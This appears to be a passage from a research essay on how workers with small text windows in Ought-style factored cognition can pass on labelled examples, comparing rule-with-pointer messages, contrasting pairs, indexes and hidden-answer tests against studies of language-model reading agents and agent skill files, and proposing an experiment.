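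Barnes's alternative to a text is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the notes fit together. If a snow detector could trigger the husky detector when the network had detected no ears or fur, they would reject that explanation as implausible. For the film reviews, a network might have a part labelled "grudging respect". A worker could run review #41 through it and get a result a few characters long, even if nobody could define the phrase. She would depend on the label being right, and the obvious way to check it would be to compare the detector's output with reviews that somebody has read in full.

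## Message designs for carrying examples

Pointing, unpacking, quoting, summarising and asking questions each lose a different part of an example, so a sender may do better by combining them. The table lists five designs for the running example, where about 200 of the 400 characters on the receiver's screen are free for content.

| Design | Characters the receiver reads | Failure it answers | Standing |
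|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule with pointers to typical cases and exceptions | About 190, plus any case she opens | Words such as "grudgingly" that need an example | Ought proposed the pointers; many language-model agents now use a similar layout |
| Two near-identical cases with opposite labels | About 80 | An example whose decisive feature the receiver can't pick out | Inferred from the theory of Goldman and Kearns; not part of Ought's experiments |
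| Two whole reviews side by side | 10,000, plus the question | Patterns that no single piece contains | Possible for the workers in Ought's 2018 taxonomy; its later character limits rule it out |
| Index with a line on each case | 1,600, spread over several workers | Not knowing which case to open | Others have tested it with language models |
| Test cases with hidden answers | About 150 | A misunderstanding that the receiver doesn't notice | Relay players did this with code; for matters of judgment it is an inference |

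### A short rule with pointers to cases

The sender writes out the rule and replaces each case with a label that points to it, so each case takes up three or four characters until the receiver needs it. Ought proposed pointers for material that is too large to send, but not for attaching cases to a rule.

Here is a message for the forty reviews, which begins with the 60-character rule from the earlier summary:

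> A review is admiring when the critic respects the film, even grudgingly. #7 is a typical example, and #23 is a grudging one. #12 is not admiring because it praises only the lead actor. If #41 is unclear, open the closest example first.

The message has 186 characters, counting spaces. The rule takes 60, the three cases 79 and the closing instruction 47. The sender has stored each case as one line from the review, followed by a label for the full text. #7 begins with "The best film I have seen this year", #23 with "Dreadful, and I'd see it again tomorrow", and #12 with "The lead is superb. Nothing around her is."

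Suppose other workers have already read review #41 in pieces, and the receiver's question is "Label #41: calls plot a mess, has seen the film three times." She reads the rule and can't tell whether three viewings are a sign of respect or part of a critic's job. The closest label is "Grudging", so she opens #23. In #23, the critic was also rude about a film but eager to see it again, and the labeller called the review admiring. She replies "Admiring, like #23". The question, message, opened line and reply total 303 characters, and the next worker can see which case she relied on.

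If she had taken the complaint about the plot as a plain sign of dislike, she would not have found #41 unclear and would have replied "Not admiring" without opening anything. The sender could prevent this by telling her to always open a case, which adds about forty characters of reading. But nothing in the message helps if the workers who read #41 left out the three viewings. The line from #23 could also mislead her, because the labeller judged a 5,000-character review and may have been responding to something else in it.

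### Two near-identical cases with opposite labels

Another sender might write "Admiring: A mess, and I've gone back twice. Not: A mess, and the lead is superb." This takes 80 characters and contains no rule. Both critics call the film a mess, so that complaint can't explain why the labels differ. The receiver can infer that going back to a film outweighs the complaint and that praise for the lead doesn't.

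The reasoning is the same as in the teaching dimension, where two cases that differ in one trait and have different labels prove that the trait matters. Such a pair might have helped the students who couldn't tell which differences between two pictures of fish mattered.

The pair is hard to find because real reviews differ in hundreds of ways, and a sender who has seen only a few of the forty can't search them all for two that nearly match. She could invent the second line, but its label would be her own guess, since the labeller never saw it. If she can guess such labels reliably, she already understands the standard, and the design would only help her pass it on, not help a group that is still looking for it.

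### Two whole reviews on one screen

The simplest way to keep an example whole is to let the receiver read more text. Ought assumes in its taxonomy that a worker has 15 minutes for a task. At 240 words a minute, she could read about 21,600 characters, slightly more than four film reviews. Reading two reviews would take seven minutes and leave her eight to compare them.

Comparing #41 with each of the forty labelled reviews in this way takes 40 workspaces and less than five hours of reading. Comparing all 820 pairs takes about 95 hours, but would take more than 51,000 hours if the reviews were split into 100-character fragments. A worker who can see both reviews could also notice grudging respect that builds up over several paragraphs.

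Showing this much text on one screen makes the design high-bandwidth oversight, which loses the small screen's protection against attacks. Two reviews may also be too few, since a labeller's habit might not be visible in fewer than five or six. A group could use large screens only for comparing labelled reviews, but the workers using them would still be exposed to whatever the reviews contain.

### An index of cases

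An index puts a short description beside each label, such as "#23 mocks the plot, rewatched it", so the receiver can open the example most like the new one.

At 40 characters a line, the index of forty reviews has 1,600 characters, and a worker with room for 200 characters of content can see five lines. Eight workers could each compare a description of #41 with five lines and pass on the best match. Two more would choose from those eight matches, and one would choose between the last two, for a total of 11 workspaces. Writing the index takes far more workspaces, since reading the forty reviews in pieces takes 1,960, but the group has to do it only once.

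Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of index with a language model in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*. In their system, ReadAgent, the model divides a text into pages at natural breaks and shortens each page into a "gist" with the page number in front. When a question arrives, the model reads all the gists, names the pages to reread, and answers with those pages restored in full.

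The main test had 2,086 multiple-choice questions on 230 articles, which averaged 4,122 words. The model was PaLM 2-L, which could take in only 8,000 tokens.

| What the model read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One page, chosen by keyword search | 70.3 |
| All the gists, about 650 words | 77.5 |
| The gists and one page | 84.1 |
| The gists and up to two pages | 86.2 |
| The whole article | 85.8 |

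The model scored about eight points lower with only the gists than with the whole article, and opening one or two pages made up the difference. It had written the gists before it saw any question, much as the sender has to describe the forty reviews before she knows what #41 will be like. Because it reused the gists, the model read 20.4 per cent fewer words over all the questions, with up to two pages opened, than if it had read the whole article each time.

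However, a single model saw every gist at once. At the same rate of compression, the gists of forty film reviews would fill about 29,000 characters, or more than seventy screens in Ought's setting. Shorter gists would need fewer screens but would carry less information. When Lee and colleagues raised the maximum page from 400 to 1,200 words, which made the gists shorter relative to the original text, accuracy with gists alone fell from 78.9 to 74.0 per cent. When the model could also open up to five pages, accuracy fell by only about one point.

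Meeting transcripts were harder. Having the model choose all the pages to open at once hardly improved on the gists alone, which gave exact answers 40.2 per cent of the time. Having it open one page before choosing the next raised this to 46.6 per cent but took up to six times as many requests. Many of the tasks asked for a summary rather than a particular fact, and for these the model often opened no pages, treating the gists as enough. Working out a labeller's standard is more like summarising than finding a fact, so a worker with an index might make the same mistake.

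### Test cases with hidden answers

The sender can add three lines from labelled reviews, with each label behind a pointer, so that the receiver can check whether she has misunderstood the rule. The receiver labels the lines herself and then opens the pointers to see the answers. Three lines of 40 characters, their pointers and a short instruction take about 150 characters. Like the tests that Relay players left in their code, these lines let the next worker check her work without asking anyone.

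Three test cases picked at random will often fail to show that a receiver disagrees with the labeller. A receiver who disagreed 22 per cent of the time, as Chopra and colleagues' students did with their teachers, would pass three random cases 47 per cent of the time and ten random cases 8 per cent of the time. The sender should therefore choose cases that most readers would get wrong without the rule, such as #23.

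A receiver who fails a test knows that something is wrong but not what. She may decide that #23 is an oddity and not change her understanding of the rule. The test works best when she can then open the full review or send a question back.

### Skill files

Many language-model agents now get instructions as skills, a format close to a rule with pointers. A skill is a folder that explains how to do one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, the agent first sees only each skill's name, of up to 64 characters, and a description of up to 1,024. If it decides to use a skill, it loads the main file, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, or about 20,000 characters. It opens any other files when it needs them. The *Specification* recommends including examples of inputs and outputs and common edge cases. It also advises against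 long chains of files that refer to one another, which is how a 400-character worker has to read a review.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without vetted skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, although results got worse on 13 tasks. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 percentage points and exhaustive ones by 0.7. This suggests that a short message can be better than a complete one, but tasks that come with exhaustive documentation may differ in other ways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the skills with other text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the added text alone.

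In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether the layout itself matters. For 82 of the SkillsBench tasks, they prepared the same knowledge as a single flat file and as a short main file that pointed to others. They used a series of checks to make sure that only the arrangement differed. GPT-5.4 then attempted each task five times in each condition.

| Condition | Attempts passed, of 410 | Pass rate (%) |
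|---|---|---|
| No skill | 119 | 29.0 |
| One flat file | 172 | 42.0 |
| Short file with pointers | 189 | 46.1 |

The version with pointers scored 4.1 points higher than the flat file, with a margin of error of 6.0 points, so the difference could be chance. It did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in four. But the layout clearly changed what the agent did. With pointers, it opened 3.85 different files per attempt instead of 1.18 and returned to them more often later in the work. On one programming task, the agent found a test it could run through a reference file and passed all five attempts, after failing all five with the flat file. The pointers helped less when success depended on exact numbers or output formats.

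Skills made almost no difference on average in ordinary software work. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public skills on ten requirements each, with four combinations of agent and model. On average, the agents passed 76.6 per cent of checks without skills and 76.9 per cent with them, and 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect. Ten requirements per skill are too few to detect small effects, but that doesn't easily explain the tiny average difference across all 3,920 comparisons. The agents already passed most checks without skills, so they had less room to improve.

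Some of the worst results came from examples. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for nearly the same kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. The agent copied the template, including the folder, and its score fell from 100 to 12.5 per cent. In 39 of the 118 comparisons where a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, the agent's work was missing or in the wrong place. Han and colleagues recommend abstract guidance over concrete templates with fixed paths and values.

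A worker who opens #23 could make a similar mistake and call every rude review admiring. A contrasting pair should protect against this better than a single case, because both of its lines are rude but only one is admiring.

The same study offers some support for self-checks. One skill led GPT-5.4-mini to install a project's testing tools and run the tests for all ten requirements. Without the skill, it installed the tools for only four. Its score rose by 41.3 points with the skill. The other three combinations nearly always installed the tools anyway and got no consistent benefit.

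Choosing the right file is a separate problem, which an index is meant to solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, drew five candidate skills for each of 23 tasks from a collection of 37,596 and ranked them by relevance. They tested the skills with three combinations of model and agent software. In 16 of the 69 resulting comparisons, the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one ranked below it.

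They then listed the operations each task required and scored every skill on each operation: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none, and −1 if the skill conflicted with the task. When they ranked the skills by average score, the new first choice passed 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than the old one, a gain of only three or four runs out of the 69 for each combination. One task involved laboratory measurements in unknown units. The old first choice could convert units only if the agent already knew them, while the new one also covered incomplete records and suspicious values.

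An index of film reviews could fail in the same way. A new review of a heist film resembles an old review of a heist film, but the label depends on the critic's attitude. The index lines would have to describe the features that matter to the labeller, and the person writing them may not know which features those are.

Agents also do worse when they must find the skill themselves. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load or pick them out among distractors. When they had to search 34,000 general skills, none written for the task, they did little better than with no skill.

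Ought's workers would also have to write their own rule and index, and the evidence on agent-written skills is mixed. Li and colleagues found that agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Some agents never found the files they had written, and some files contained errors stated with confidence. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that agents did better with self-written skills than with none, but not as well as with human-written ones.

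### An experiment to compare the designs

All these agents could read far more than 400 characters, and most of what they received was procedure that software could check. An experiment on passing examples would need people or models to label new cases by someone else's standard, with the same text limit in every condition. After its film-review experiment, Ought also wrote that all judges should have the same amount to read, and that a future version should decide more of the analysis in advance.

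One person would label 140 film reviews as admiring or not. Senders would read forty of them with their labels, and the other hundred would stay hidden until the test. Each receiver would read one new review in full, so that any mistake came from the message and not from reading in pieces. She could read at most 400 characters about the labelled reviews:

| Condition | What the 400 characters contain |
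|---|---|
| No message | Nothing |
| Rule only | A description of the standard |
| Quotations only | Lines from the reviews with their labels |
| Rule with pointers | A message of up to 200 characters and up to 200 characters of opened cases |
| Contrasting pair | Two similar passages with opposite labels |

Text that a receiver opens through a pointer has to count towards her limit. Otherwise receivers with pointers would do better simply because they could read more.

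The condition without a message shows how well receivers label reviews using only their own idea of admiration. If they already label 90 reviews in 100 correctly, no message can add much, so the experiment needs a labeller whose standard is somewhat unusual. She should also relabel some of the reviews a few weeks later. If she agrees with herself only 85 per cent of the time, receivers can't be expected to do much better than that.

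With 100 reviews per condition and accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error for each condition is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is √2 times as large, about 6.5 points. An observed difference must therefore be about 13 points, twice its standard error, to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 13 points, the experiment would detect it only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detection requires a true difference of about 18 points. A gap of 4.1 points, as in Chen and colleagues' study, would need about 960 reviews per condition just to reach the significance threshold.

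Using the same hundred reviews in every condition would make smaller differences detectable, because some reviews are easy to label whatever the message. If there are only 20 reviews that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong, the smallest detectable difference between the two falls to about 9 points.

These figures treat the 100 judgments as independent, so each should come from a different person. Several senders are also necessary, since 100 people who read the same message mostly test that message, including any odd wording, rather than its type. Ten senders could each write a message of every type, with ten receivers for each message. The senders should write the four types in different orders, because someone who has just written a rule will choose quotations to fit it.

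The 500 receivers would spend about 30 hours reading, and the ten senders about 23 hours on the labelled reviews. Not counting the time for writing, that is about as much time as participants spent in Ought's SAT sessions.

The experiment could also use language models as receivers, which would make it cheaper to run with many more reviews. A model can start each judgment with no memory of earlier tasks, so they wouldn't influence it. But the results might not carry over to people, or even to other models. In Han and colleagues' study, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in different agent software.
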